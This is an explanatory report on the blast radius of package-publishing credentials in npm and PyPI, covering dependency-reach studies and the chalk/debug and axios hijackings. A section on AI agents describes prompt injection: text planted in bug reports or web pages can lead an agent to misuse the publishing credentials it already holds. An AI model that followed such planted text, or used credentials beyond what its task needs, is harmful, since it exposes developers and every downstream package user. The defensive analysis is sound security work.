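# The blast radius of a single credential in software ecosystems that use AI agents

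## Packages, publishing rights and credentials

A software package is a bundle of code that its author offers for other programmers to use. Programmers download packages from public services called registries, such as npm, which holds more than three million JavaScript packages, and PyPI, its counterpart for Python. Releasing a new version on a registry requires a publishing credential, which can be a login, a string of characters stored in a file, or a temporary identity that the registry accepts from an automated job. The blast radius of a credential is everything that someone could alter or expose by misusing it, either directly or through software that depends on what the credential controls. AI agents are language models that can run commands and use tools to carry out a task. They now work on the machines where developers keep these credentials and in the automated jobs that release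 software, so an agent could also misuse a credential.

### How one package brings in others

A programmer lists the packages a program uses in a configuration file, and these are the program's direct dependencies. Each package has its own list of dependencies, which have lists of their own. A package installed because another package needs it is a transitive dependency. The installation tool follows all these lists and downloads every package on them.

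A project can depend on many more packages than its programmer declares. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a Java project whose programmer declared eight packages and ended up with 127. Arafat also counted the dependencies of 50 popular packages in each of ten ecosystems. The npm packages declared 30.9 dependencies on average and ended up with 83.7, including tools that only the package's own developers need. The npm totals vary widely, with a standard deviation of 134.6, so a few packages with very large dependency trees account for much of that average. The Python packages declared 4.2 dependencies on average and ended up with 10.2.

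Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019), in *Small World with High Risks*, studied the history of npm up to April 2018 and found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the accounts with the right to publish new versions. JavaScript does not separate the privileges of code from different packages, so a ten-line utility deep in the dependency tree has the same rights as the application that contains it. Outside a browser, those rights include reading files and using the network. Until July 2026, npm also ran dependencies' setup scripts automatically during installation. Version 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), runs them only if the user allows it. A package's ordinary code still runs whenever the program calls it.

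Few programmers know every package their software depends on. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) found that maintainers usually know their direct dependencies but have a much less clear idea of the indirect ones. The best-known example is left-pad, an 11-line npm package that adds characters to the start of text. In March 2016 its author, in a dispute over the name of another package, used rights he legitimately held to delete everything he had published. More than five thousand packages broke, over 2% of npm at the time, and some of their maintainers had not known that they depended on left-pad.

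How fast a new release spreads depends on how a project's configuration file specifies its dependencies. The file can specify one exact version, which is called pinning, or allow a range, such as anything newer than a given version. With a range, the same installation command can fetch different code on different days. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every package in the dependency tree until someone regenerates it. It also delays security fixes, and Zimmermann and colleagues observed that developers often prefer to stay up to date.

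### The right to publish and the right to change the code

Most open-source projects keep their source code in a repository on a hosting service such as GitHub. Package registries such as npm, which GitHub owns, and PyPI keep separate lists of who can publish each package. On npm, the account that first publishes a package becomes its maintainer and can add others. On PyPI, a maintainer can upload releases, while an owner can also add collaborators and delete files, releases or the whole project, according to PyPI's *Common questions*.

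Under npm's basic publishing model, a package need not link to any public source code, and the people who write the code need not have the right to publish it. An attacker with a maintainer's registry account can therefore release code that never appeared in the repository, where other contributors might have noticed it. In July 2018 someone used a maintainer's compromised credentials to release a malicious version of the popular package eslint-scope, which tried to send users' local files to a remote server. Someone who can change the repository but cannot publish may also add harmful code that a maintainer then releases unknowingly.

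### What each kind of credential can change, and for how long

Either a maintainer publishes a release to the registry by hand, or a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) workflow publishes it. A workflow is an automated job that tests, builds or releases software when something happens in a repository. Each method has its own credentials.

A maintainer who publishes to npm by hand logs in to a session that lasts two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). Publishing during the session requires two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a security key. The session covers every package the maintainer may publish. The account gives broader access, since its owner can also appoint new maintainers and create more credentials.

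Automated jobs cannot easily answer a request for a second factor, so for years they used tokens. A token is a string of characters that stands in for a username and password, and anyone who copies it can use it. The damage a thief could do with one depends on the registry's design. npm's older "classic" tokens gave broad access to the account, and GitHub revoked them all in December 2025. By contrast, a PyPI token can upload releases but cannot log in, delete a project or change its collaborators (Python Software Foundation, 2020). It may still cover every project its owner can publish, and it works until somebody revokes it.

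Both registries also offer tokens limited to certain packages. A PyPI token can be limited to a single project. According to npm's *About access tokens*, an npm token can cover up to 50 packages or groups of packages, unless its creator chooses all packages, and it never has more rights than the user who created it. Under GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), a new npm token that can publish lasts seven days by default and 90 at most. Its creator can let it skip two-factor authentication, which overrides the protections on the account and the package. Since August 2026 such a token can no longer add maintainers or create other tokens, and npm plans to end direct publishing by token in January 2027. Another type of token cannot publish directly. It places a version in a queue, which npm calls staging, until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. It can still mark existing versions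 as deprecated and move the labels that point users to a particular version.

The difference between stealing a token and stealing an account matters in practice. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. In six, the attacker held only a publishing token, and in the other six, the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole registry account. The cases come from public write-ups, so the even split is weak evidence of how common each kind is.

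Trusted publishing does away with the stored token. The maintainer registers one named workflow with the registry. When that workflow runs, its hosting service issues a signed statement identifying it, and the registry checks the statement against its records before letting the workflow publish the package. According to PyPI, the token it issues to the workflow behaves like any other project-limited token, except that it expires after 15 minutes. When both the package and its repository are public, npm also automatically attaches a provenance attestation, which is a signed record of the workflow and source that built the release. The attestation gives no assurance that the code is safe.

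Each publishing token lasts only fifteen minutes, but the workflow can obtain a new one at every run, so whoever controls the workflow in effect holds a permanent credential. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* therefore advises projects to treat a trusted workflow as if it were a token. By default, anybody who can commit freely to the repository can also change the publishing workflow. So trusted publishing partly rejoins the right to commit code and the right to publish releases, which the registry had kept apart, and a person with no registry account may be able to cause a release. Removing someone from the PyPI project does not take away this ability, because the trusted workflow belongs to the project and stays registered.

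### What a workflow holds

Workflows also hold credentials for tasks other than publishing. Projects store secrets for them, such as passwords for cloud services. GitHub also generates a new token for each job, which lets the job act on the repository and expires when the job ends. When GitHub (2021) first let projects restrict this token, the token could write to several of GitHub's services by default, except in jobs that outsiders started by proposing changes from their own copies of the repository.

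These credentials are available in the same place where other people's code runs. A typical job installs the project's dependencies and then runs its tests, which runs code from every package the tests touch. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that an attacker who can run commands inside a job may be able to take its secrets or use its token. To keep other people's code away from the right to publish, PyPI recommends building a release in one job and publishing it from another that does almost nothing else, and npm recommends a read-only token for installing private packages.

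### How an agent comes to hold the same rights

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with tools, credentials and an objective. Often nobody decides to give the agent its credentials. When a developer starts a coding agent on a laptop, it runs under the developer's user account, and its commands have the developer's rights. If the developer is logged in to a registry or keeps a token in a file, the agent may be able to use that access. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials and permissions that are simply available where a program runs. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) realized mid-session that the agent could run scripts on his machine and said it could "do anything it wants."

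An agentic workflow is a CI/CD workflow in which an agent decides and performs some of the steps. The agent starts with the job's token and any secrets the job receives. If the job can publish packages, the agent can too, even when its task is to sort bug reports.

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the rights its task requires. This is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will choose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this flexibility tempts developers to provide a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Many agent products ask the user to approve risky actions, but one vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of such requests. Although most of those actions were presumably harmless, a person who approves requests that often is a weak check on the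 harmful ones.

Rights that an agent does not need are a greater risk because the agent may do things its user did not want, and prompt injection is the main reason to expect this. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone who places text where an agent will read it, such as in a bug report or on a web page, may get the agent to follow that text as an instruction. The attacker needs no credential because the agent already has one. Repositories make the problem harder because their documentation contains many genuine commands that an agent is supposed to follow. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that better detection can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it, and that explicit constraints should therefore set what an agent may do. In its example, an agent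 that fixes a failing test should not thereby gain the right to change the release process. Such limits also help when there is no attacker and the model has misjudged the situation.

### Three parts of the blast radius

The first part of the blast radius is what the credential can change directly. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured this for tokens that website owners had exposed by accident. A scan of some 10 million websites found 119 working GitHub tokens, which together could change 9,720 repositories belonging to 241 accounts. Twenty of the tokens could alter CI/CD workflows, and 20 could publish packages. Some tokens opened no repositories, while one opened 3,496. These tokens had been handled carelessly, so they may not resemble tokens in general. Owners can also misjudge a credential's reach. A developer of firmware for radio transmitters, which many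 drone and toy manufacturers use, first told the researchers that the exposed credentials could only read public repositories. After checking, the developer acknowledged that they gave full access.

The second part is who receives the change. Zimmermann and colleagues supplied the standard measures. The package reach of a package *p*, written PR(*p*), is the set of all packages that depend on *p* directly or transitively. The maintainer reach of an account *m* combines the reach of every package that the account can publish:

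MR(*m*) = the union of PR(*p*) over all packages *p* that *m* maintains

Maintainer reach is the union of the reaches of an account's packages, so a package that depends on more than one of them counts once. If an account maintains two packages with reaches of 100 and 80, and 50 packages depend on both, its maintainer reach is 130. On npm, a few accounts reach a very large share of the registry.

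Reach is an imperfect guide to the number of victims. It counts packages whose users will not receive a malicious version because they have pinned a safe one, and it leaves out private applications, which never appear on the registry. The number of victims also depends on the exposure window, the time between a malicious version's release and its removal or quarantine, because only people who install or update during that window get the bad version from the registry.

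The third part is the further credentials that the misuse exposes. Malicious code that runs on a developer's machine or in a workflow can read the credentials it finds there. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists what one malicious add-on for AI agents was built to collect in July 2026 from workstations, CI/CD machines and agents' working folders. The list includes keys for logging in to other computers, cloud credentials, and tokens for code repositories and package managers. Each of these has its own blast radius, and if one of them can be used to publish a popular package, the process can start again.

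Stopping it requires credential rotation, which means revoking every credential that may have leaked and issuing new ones. People often only delete the exposed copy, which is easier. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues began notifying the owners of exposed credentials for GitHub and 13 other services, the number still visible on websites had fallen by half, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%.

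## Dependency-graph studies of how far one account can reach

npm publishes the dependencies of every package and the accounts that can release it. Researchers can therefore work out how many packages one account could affect without downloading any code or touching anybody's credentials. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for the whole of npm, and later researchers took over their definitions. Their figures describe npm in April 2018, when it was less than a quarter of its present size.

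### How the npm study measured reach

Zimmermann and colleagues treated npm as a graph in which each package is a point and an arrow runs from each package to every package it needs. They counted regular dependencies, which npm installs along with a package, but not development dependencies, which only the people working on a package install. They built the graph from npm's records of 5,386,239 releases, and it held 676,539 packages and 4,543,473 dependencies. A total of 199,327 accounts had the right to publish those packages.

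Following the arrows backwards from a package gives its package reach, and combining the reach of all an account's packages gives its maintainer reach. Following the arrows forwards leads to everything the package needs, and the study calls these its implicitly trusted packages. The accounts that can publish any of those are its implicitly trusted maintainers. If M(*q*) is the set of accounts that can publish package *q*, the two forward measures are:

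- ITP(*p*), implicitly trusted packages: all packages that *p* depends on, directly or transitively
- ITM(*p*), implicitly trusted maintainers: the union of M(*q*) over all packages *q* in ITP(*p*)

Maintainer reach measures how many packages one account could damage, and the number of implicitly trusted maintainers measures how many accounts could damage one package.

Counting accounts as well as packages matters because a programmer can split one piece of software into twenty tiny packages and publish them all from one account. A project that uses all of them relies on twenty more packages but only one more account.

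Package reach leaves out the package itself, so the full set of registry packages a credential can affect includes both the packages it can publish and the packages those reach.

### An example with five packages

Suppose Ana publishes packages a and b, Ben publishes c, and two other people publish d and e. Package c depends on a, d depends on c, and e depends on both b and c.

| Package | Publisher | Needs directly | Package reach | Implicitly trusted packages | Implicitly trusted maintainers |
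|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ana | nothing | c, d, e | none | none |
| b | Ana | nothing | e | none | none |
| c | Ben | a | d, e | a | Ana |
| d | someone else | c | none | a, c | Ana, Ben |
| e | someone else | b, c | none | a, b, c | Ana, Ben |

Ana's maintainer reach is c, d and e. Package e depends on both of her packages but counts once. Including her own packages, a and b, her credential can affect all five. Ben's can affect c, d and e.

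Now suppose Ana makes a token that can publish only b. Whoever steals it can touch b and e. If the token could publish only a, the thief could touch a, c, d and e. So limiting a token to one package can remove most of its blast radius or very little of it, depending on the package.

The reach column and the trusted-packages column each hold six entries because they list the same pairs of packages from opposite ends. The average package in this small registry therefore reaches 1.2 others and has 1.2 trusted packages. The two averages are always equal, but the entries are spread differently across the packages. Ana's package a reaches the most packages and has no trusted packages, while e reaches none and has three trusted packages. An average is a poor guide to the worst case, because a registry in which all the others depend on one package can have the same average as a registry without such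 a hub.

### What the npm graph looked like in 2018

An average installation had to trust roughly 80 packages and 40 maintainers, although the average package declared only 2.8 dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011. Each of those dependencies brought in more. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 on average, but 643 of them relied on more than 100.

The study also gives an average package reach of about 230, which does not match its average trust. The two averages must be equal when taken over the same set of packages, so Zimmermann and colleagues presumably used different sets. The figures for the most influential packages and accounts do not depend on these averages, and they matter more here.

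The five packages with the longest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly 20% to 25% of the npm registry. Only 391 accounts, or 0.2% of all maintainers, could each affect more than 10,000 packages, but that was up from 59 in 2015, 163 in 2016 and 249 in 2017. Part of that rise reflects npm's growth, because an account passes a fixed threshold more easily in a larger registry.

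To measure the combined reach of several accounts, the researchers started with the account that reached the most packages, then repeatedly added whichever account contributed the most packages not yet covered. Twenty accounts reached more than half of npm, and each account after that added little. In the five-package example, this procedure picks Ana first, and adding Ben gains nothing because Ana already reaches every package he does.

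Choosing the best possible group of accounts is a hard computational problem, and this step-by-step procedure only approximates the answer. These twenty accounts did reach half the registry, so the smallest group that could do it had twenty members or fewer.

The same concentration makes defence easier. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a program that would train the most influential maintainers, confirm their identities and secure their accounts. They assumed a vetted account no longer posed a risk and left it out of the count. Vetting about 140 accounts halved the average number of implicitly trusted maintainers, and vetting about 600 brought it below five.

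The researchers describe the first result as halving the risk, which holds if all accounts are about equally likely to be compromised. Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. A package that trusts 40 accounts then has a 3.9% chance that at least one is compromised, and a package that trusts 20 has a 2.0% chance. Vetting influential accounts would reduce the risk by more than half if attackers prefer those accounts, and by less if vetted maintainers still mishandle their tokens, which the researchers warn could happen.

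The study also considered reviewing code instead of people. Reviewing the 300 most influential packages would halve the average number of unreviewed packages a user has to trust. But somebody would have to review every new release, and a single update to each of the 400 most popular packages totaled more than 100,000 changed lines.

### The two attacks of 2018

Two attacks that year let the researchers compare real targets with the rest of the registry. The first was the malicious release of eslint-scope, part of eslint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. Projects usually list such a tool as a development dependency, which the ordinary measure leaves out, so the researchers added packages that list it directly as a development dependency. By this count, eslint-scope reached more than 100,000 packages, and 347 other packages reached even more.

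The second target was event-stream. Its maintainer gave publishing rights to an attacker, who then removed the maintainer and became the sole owner. By the usual measure, event-stream reached 5,466 packages in April 2018, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

The two reach figures are not comparable, since only the first includes development dependencies. Neither attacker had hit one of the very largest packages. Hundreds of targets had at least as much reach as eslint-scope, and more than a thousand had at least as much as event-stream, so protecting only the top twenty accounts would leave many of these targets exposed.

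### Python and other ecosystems

Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues (2021), in *I Know What You Imported Last Summer*, applied the same measures to 206,296 packages on PyPI. In 2019, each of the top 10,000 packages relied on code from an average of 49 maintainers, more than twice the figure for npm's popular packages a year earlier. The five packages with the widest reach each affected between 28,000 and 32,000 others, around 15% of the registry. The average maintainer reached 338 packages.

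The PyPI figures are rougher than npm's. Only about 34,000 of the packages, roughly one in six, declared dependencies in the data PyPI publishes, and others may have had dependencies that became visible only during installation. The researchers also stopped following the top five packages' dependencies after five steps. Both limits make the reach figures too low.

Maintainers were harder still to count because Bagmar and colleagues identified them by the email addresses in each package's description, and many of these addresses belong to groups. One community's address appeared on 5,331 packages. The next-largest count, 1,090 packages, belonged to an individual who had registered misspelled versions of popular names so that impostors could not. Few people would deliberately depend on such packages, so that account probably had little reach.

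Registries also differ in how they list maintainers. Using data from mid-2020, Bellon's *The Impact of Maintainers on Package Ecosystem Security* reports 744 maintainers for the 500 most depended-on packages on npm, 174 for those on Cargo (the Rust registry), and 65 for those on PyPI. PyPI's much lower count does not show that fewer people could publish there, because many of its packages listed a single address for a whole foundation or company. Account concentration can be safely compared between registries only if both lists record actual publishing rights.

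Counting dependencies avoids the problem with maintainers but measures something narrower. For projects in ten ecosystems, Arafat divided the number of transitive dependencies by the number of direct ones. The average ratio was 24.7 for Maven (Java), 4.3 for npm, 1.5 for PyPI and 0.3 for CocoaPods (Apple platforms). A few extreme projects pull the averages up, and the median was 4.0 for Maven and just under 1 for npm.

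Maven projects ended up with 80.3 dependencies on average, slightly fewer than npm packages, so a Java project does not trust six times as many packages as a JavaScript one. Java programmers declare fewer dependencies themselves and receive more indirectly. The number they declare is also a poor guide to the total, because direct and transitive counts were only weakly related in Maven projects, with a rank correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.91 on PyPI.

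Arafat then estimates that a flawed Maven package affects about 24 times as many projects as depend on it directly. This estimate is doubtful because the ratio measures how many packages a project brings in, not how many projects a package reaches. As the five-package example shows, these two numbers can be very different for the same package. The study also has no maintainer data, so it can't show how many accounts control the 80 packages.

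### How concentrated PyPI is in 2026

Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, measured concentration across a whole registry, using data they collected in February 2026 on 718,750 PyPI packages and 2,070,814 dependencies. They wanted to identify the packages that most deserve financial and practical support, so they modelled what happens when a package's upkeep improves or declines. They did not study compromised credentials.

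They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its recent activity. They then changed the score and multiplied the change by the number of packages affected:

impact of *p* = change in the score of *p* × (1 + the number of packages in PR(*p*))

The 1 stands for the package itself. One scenario raises every score to 10, and the other lowers every score to 0. For each scenario, the researchers listed the packages with the most impact until they had covered 80% of the total, then combined the two lists into a set of 730 packages, or 0.10% of PyPI. This set accounted for 80% of the modelled impact when maintenance improved and 82% when it declined. None of 10,000 random selections of 730 packages came close to either share.

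The 80% is a share of all the effects added together, not the share of PyPI that the 730 packages reach. In the five-package example, if every score changes by the same amount, the impacts of a, b, c, d and e are in the proportion 4, 2, 3, 1 and 1, totaling 11. Ana's two packages account for 6 of the 11, or 55%, although her credential reaches all five packages. A package that depends on several influential packages adds to the total several times, whereas maintainer reach counts it once.

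The maintenance scores cause a second difference. A package that already scores 0 cannot score lower, so the model assigns it no impact when maintenance declines, however many packages depend on it. A thief who could publish a new version of that abandoned package would still reach all of them. The list of 730 is therefore not a list of the accounts that most need protection.

The finding that impact is concentrated in a small group of packages is more robust than the list of packages in that group. Tsakpinis and colleagues also ranked packages by PageRank, an older measure that scores each point in a network by the number and importance of the points that link to it. The top 730 packages by PageRank accounted for 85% of the modelled impact when maintenance declined. Of all the packages on the two lists, fewer than half appeared on both.

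Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, checked the dependencies of 1,077,946 npm packages, about a quarter of the registry in late 2023, against 1,515 known security flaws. About 61% of the packages depended on at least one other, and 23 of the flaws accounted for half of all matches.

These flaws are accidental, unlike the malicious releases from a hijacked account, but both spread along the same dependencies. An old flaw persists in projects that fail to update, while a malicious release hits those that update quickly. The study is therefore good evidence that a great many packages depend on a few, but weak evidence about who would receive a bad release.

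None of these later researchers recalculated maintainer reach for all of npm, so the finding that twenty accounts could reach half the registry describes 2018. The newer work makes it likely that reach is still highly concentrated, but it gives no current figure.

### Packages that depend on one person

Many packages have only one maintainer. Open Source Security (2025), a blog about open-source software, reported that about 7 million of the 11.8 million open-source projects catalogued by ecosyste.ms had a single maintainer. The catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known count had just one.

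Most of those projects probably have few users, but the pattern extends to popular packages. Of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month, about half had one maintainer. The share fell only among the most downloaded packages, where nine of the ten with more than a billion downloads had several maintainers. Many people also maintain more than one package alone. About 900,000 accounts held over 4 million single-maintainer packages on npm.

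Tsakpinis and colleagues found that 311 of their 730 high-impact PyPI packages, or 43%, had only one maintainer each. They counted one maintainer if a person owned the source-code repository, and all the listed members if an organisation owned it. The owner of a personal repository may have given other people publishing rights on PyPI, and most members of a large organisation may have none, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many accounts can publish each package. It is still close to the npm share, which was counted differently.

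Each extra maintainer is another account that can publish a package, and an attacker needs only one, so having a single maintainer does not necessarily make a package more likely to be hijacked. In 2018 the 5,000 most popular npm packages had 2.83 maintainers on average. Measured by the number of implicitly trusted maintainers, a package with one careful maintainer is safer than the same package with three.

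A lone maintainer, however, has no colleague with publishing rights who might notice a strange release or withdraw it while the maintainer is asleep. Open Source Security argues that the real risk is an underpaid and overworked person. Neither that article nor the PyPI study tested whether single-maintainer packages are compromised more often or take longer to recover.

### Where the measure overstates reach

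Maintainer reach counts every package that could receive a malicious release. Several things shrink the number that actually would.

The measure counts packages regardless of how much they are used, so a package that nobody has installed for years counts as much as one inside a bank's website. Position in the dependency graph is a poor guide to use. On PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between a package's PageRank and its downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of users too, because automated jobs download the same package repeatedly and stored copies hide some installations. For eslint-scope, the modified reach was over 100,000 packages, while Bellon puts the number of npm accounts affected at about 4,500. The two figures count different things, and reading the first as a number of victims would be badly misleading.

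**Pinning.** The graph doesn't show whether a package has pinned its dependency, which can make a large difference to how many packages an attacker reaches. If Ben pins package a in package c, a malicious release of a stays out of c, d and e until he updates the pin. An attacker with Ana's credential could still put bad code into e through b, so the attack would immediately affect three packages (a, b and e) instead of five.

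Suppose instead that the publisher of d pins c, and Ben accepts any new version of a. Anyone who installs d gets the exact version of c that d's publisher chose, but that version still brings in the newest a, so they get the malicious release. Pinning protects a project only if the pin is on the compromised package itself, and a project can't pin most of its dependencies.

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured how much pinning direct dependencies reduces exposure. They worked out what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects on five dates over a year, then did the same with every direct dependency pinned. They measured exposure by counting the dependencies anywhere in the tree that would accept a new version automatically. Pinning reduced the average from 432 to 428.

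Pinning increased exposure for projects with 498 or more dependencies. This happens because strict version requirements conflict more often than loose ones, and when two packages require different versions of a third, npm can install both. The extra copies can bring in further dependencies that accept updates automatically. About 26% of the projects that were not npm packages had that many dependencies.

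A lock file protects the project that keeps it, but a package cannot pass its lock file on to the projects that use it. The study left lock files out of its simulation, so its averages overstate the exposure of applications that use them.

He et al. estimated that if 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, malicious updates would spread almost 30% less far on average. If npm also let packages pass on their complete pinned dependency trees, the reduction could reach 75%. A dependency graph that ignores pins therefore exaggerates reach most where a widely used package has pinned a dependency. Pins in ordinary projects are much more numerous but change the measured reach only a little.

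Reach also doesn't account for how long a malicious release stays available. The 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed involved 41 malicious releases. A rule that refuses any version less than a day old would have kept out 36 of them, because registries or maintainers had removed most within that time. This figure comes from public reports, which may leave out attacks that went unnoticed for longer. Still, a package that updates its dependencies once a month is unlikely to install a version that is available for only a few hours.

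Maintainer reach assumes the attacker has stolen a whole account. For a stolen token it is an upper limit, exact only if the token allows publishing everything its owner can publish.

### Where the measure understates reach

The same graph also misses people and software that a compromise could affect, and some accounts that could cause one.

The usual measure of reach excludes development tools, but the eslint-scope attack ran on the machines of people who used one. Such machines often hold publishing credentials, so a development tool with a modest score can give an attacker more credentials than a library with a high one. Counting development dependencies raises the score. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for eslint-scope, but they counted only direct dependencies.

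**Software outside the registry.** The npm registry's graph leaves out private applications and many add-ons for AI agents. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) found that 98% of the 3,413 agent add-ons exposed to axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, had inherited it through their dependencies. Someone using only the npm graph would miss all of these.

Zimmermann and colleagues call their results a lower limit because they counted only accounts with publishing rights, not people who can change a project's source code. This omission is more serious when workflows publish automatically.

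Suppose Ana sets up a workflow that releases package a whenever its repository changes, and Carl has permission to change the repository. Carl has no npm account, so his maintainer reach is zero. But anyone who steals his GitHub login can trigger a release of a, and so affect a, c, d and e. The workflow has the same reach as a token for a, and the list of maintainers doesn't show it as a separate account.

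This arrangement is now common among active packages. Santos-Grueiro found records of a publishing workflow for 42% of sampled npm packages and 37% of sampled PyPI packages. The share across whole registries is probably lower, because the samples favour packages that release often, and those are the most likely to automate their releases. Even so, a ranking of maintainers would leave out a credential that matters for a large share of active packages. Including it would require counting everyone who can change each workflow, and much of that information is private.

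The graph gives every listed maintainer account equal weight. An account that several employees of a company share counts once, although any of them could lose the password. An account with a security key counts the same as one with a token that its owner forgot in a file years ago. Equal weighting distorts the number of accounts a package trusts more than the reach of any one account. A package that trusts 20 well-protected accounts may be safer than one that trusts three poorly protected ones.

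A package's list of maintainers can change between one snapshot and the next. The person who received the rights to event-stream could have had no reach the day before, then gained a reach of more than 5,000 packages through one change to the list. A survey of high-reach accounts taken a week earlier would have correctly identified the old maintainer but could have left out the new one.

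## Incident reports of what a hijacked package reached before removal

In three recent attacks, registries and security firms counted part of what the stolen credentials affected. One attacker got malicious code into a tenth of the cloud environments that a security firm examined, and earned about 20 dollars. Another released two malicious versions of a Python library, and nearly half of the library's installations over the next two and a half hours fetched one of them.

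### Chalk, debug and the 34% estimate

On 8 September 2025 an attacker took over an npm account by phishing its owner, the maintainer of chalk, which colours text in command-line programs, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The account could publish about 80 packages, and the attacker released malicious versions of about 20 of them, according to Exiger's *How a Single Compromise Threatened 34% of npm* (2025). Debug had about 357 million downloads a week, and chalk about 300 million.

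Exiger, which analyses supply-chain risks for companies, put the possible blast radius at 3.3 million direct and 20.2 million transitive dependants, or about 34% of npm. That percentage implies a total of about 60 million, but npm has only a few million packages, so Exiger probably counted every version of each package separately. A package with 50 old releases that need chalk would then count 50 times, even if nobody has installed most of them for years. The 34% is therefore not comparable with the 20% to 25% of npm that Zimmermann and colleagues found a single package could reach in 2018. Exiger describes its figure as a theoretical maximum, which assumes that nothing stopped the malicious versions from spreading.

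Exiger also found about 25,800 packages on Cargo and 11,500 on PyPI that depend on this maintainer's libraries, so the estimate extends beyond npm.

The cloud security firm Wiz reported in *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) that 99% of cloud environments already contained at least one of the targeted packages. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, and afterwards Wiz found the malicious code in at least 10% of environments. An environment counts as reached if any one of its programs contains the code, so the share of programs reached was probably well below 10%. The targeted packages also included a few from other accounts, although debug was by far the most widespread.

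Most of the drop from 99% to 10% probably comes from the short window, lock files and pins. Version numbers also mattered. Wiz lists only one malicious version of each package, and chalk's was 5.6.1, so a project that accepted only version 4 of chalk could not have received it.

The losses were smaller still. In *all to steal a couple dollars*, a reader's comment on the news site LWN, TheJH (2025) quoted a count by the Security Alliance, a cryptocurrency security group. The group found that the attacker had taken about five cents of the cryptocurrency ether and about 20 dollars more. The count dates from the day of the attack and would miss later thefts, but Wiz also described the losses as minimal.

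The malicious code reached a tenth of cloud environments but gained the attacker little, because it worked only in web browsers and did nothing on servers. It redirected cryptocurrency payments made by visitors to websites built with a malicious version. Visitors could lose money only if they made such a payment before the owner rebuilt the site, and most websites don't handle cryptocurrency. The code also broke some projects' builds, so programmers noticed it quickly.

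The 20 dollars therefore reflects what the attacker chose to do with the account and is a poor measure of its reach. Code that copied credentials from developers' machines could have done far more damage in the same two hours. The figure also omits the many hours that companies spent checking their systems. Wiz considers those hours the real damage and compares the incident to a "denial-of-service" attack on the industry.

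### Axios and its three-hour window

On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a library for web requests with about 100 million downloads a week. Around 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026).

According to the project's post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list, the attacker posed as a company founder and gained the maintainer's trust over about two weeks, then took control of the maintainer's computer and with it the npm account. The table combines times from the post-mortem and from Huntress, a security firm that monitors its customers' computers.

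| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:59, 30 March | The attacker publishes a separate malicious package for axios to install |
| 00:05, 31 March | An automated scanner flags that package as malware |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1, which depends on it |
| 00:23 | First infection among Huntress's customers, 89 seconds later |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, a malicious release in the older line |
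| 01:38 | A second maintainer proposes a warning on the bad versions and contacts npm |
| 03:15 | npm removes both malicious axios versions |

By these times, the first version was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. Huntress and Datadog put the removal later, at about 03:30 and 03:40. The scanner had flagged the malicious component 16 minutes before the first bad axios release, so the length of the window depended mostly on the response.

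The attacker slowed that response because they also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete warnings that users had posted in the project's repository. The second maintainer had fewer rights and could not revoke the attacker's access. With only a stolen publishing token, the attacker could have released the same two versions but could not have deleted the warnings.

Huntress saw at least 135 machines among its customers contact the attacker's server, but this count can't be scaled up to a worldwide total. Many of the victims may never have chosen axios, since Huntress found the malicious package arriving through several programs, including a WordPress developers' toolkit and apparently OpenClaw, an AI agent. In *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026), the security firm NVISO reports seeing the package mainly on developers' workstations and in Docker containers,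 which are packaged environments for running programs.

The malicious code was meant to give the attacker remote control of a machine, so it could have done much more harm than the code in chalk. Datadog found that mistakes in the code limited the damage. On Linux, it sent the attacker lists of files and then crashed when it ran in a container, as many automated jobs do. On Windows, it set itself to run again at each login, but the remote control did not start on the first run.

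### Why trusted publishing did not protect axios

Axios had already adopted trusted publishing for its 1.x versions. According to npm's records, which Datadog examined, the last good release came from the project's registered workflow, and the malicious release came directly from the maintainer's account. npm accepted both because registering a workflow did not remove the maintainers' own publishing rights.

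Published accounts differ on which personal credential the attacker used. Huntress describes a long-lived token. The post-mortem mentions only the account's credentials, and the maintainer later said the attacker could have taken over logged-in browser sessions. The maintainer had two-factor authentication enabled and at first suspected that the attacker had used a recovery code. Any of these credentials would have let the attacker bypass the workflow.

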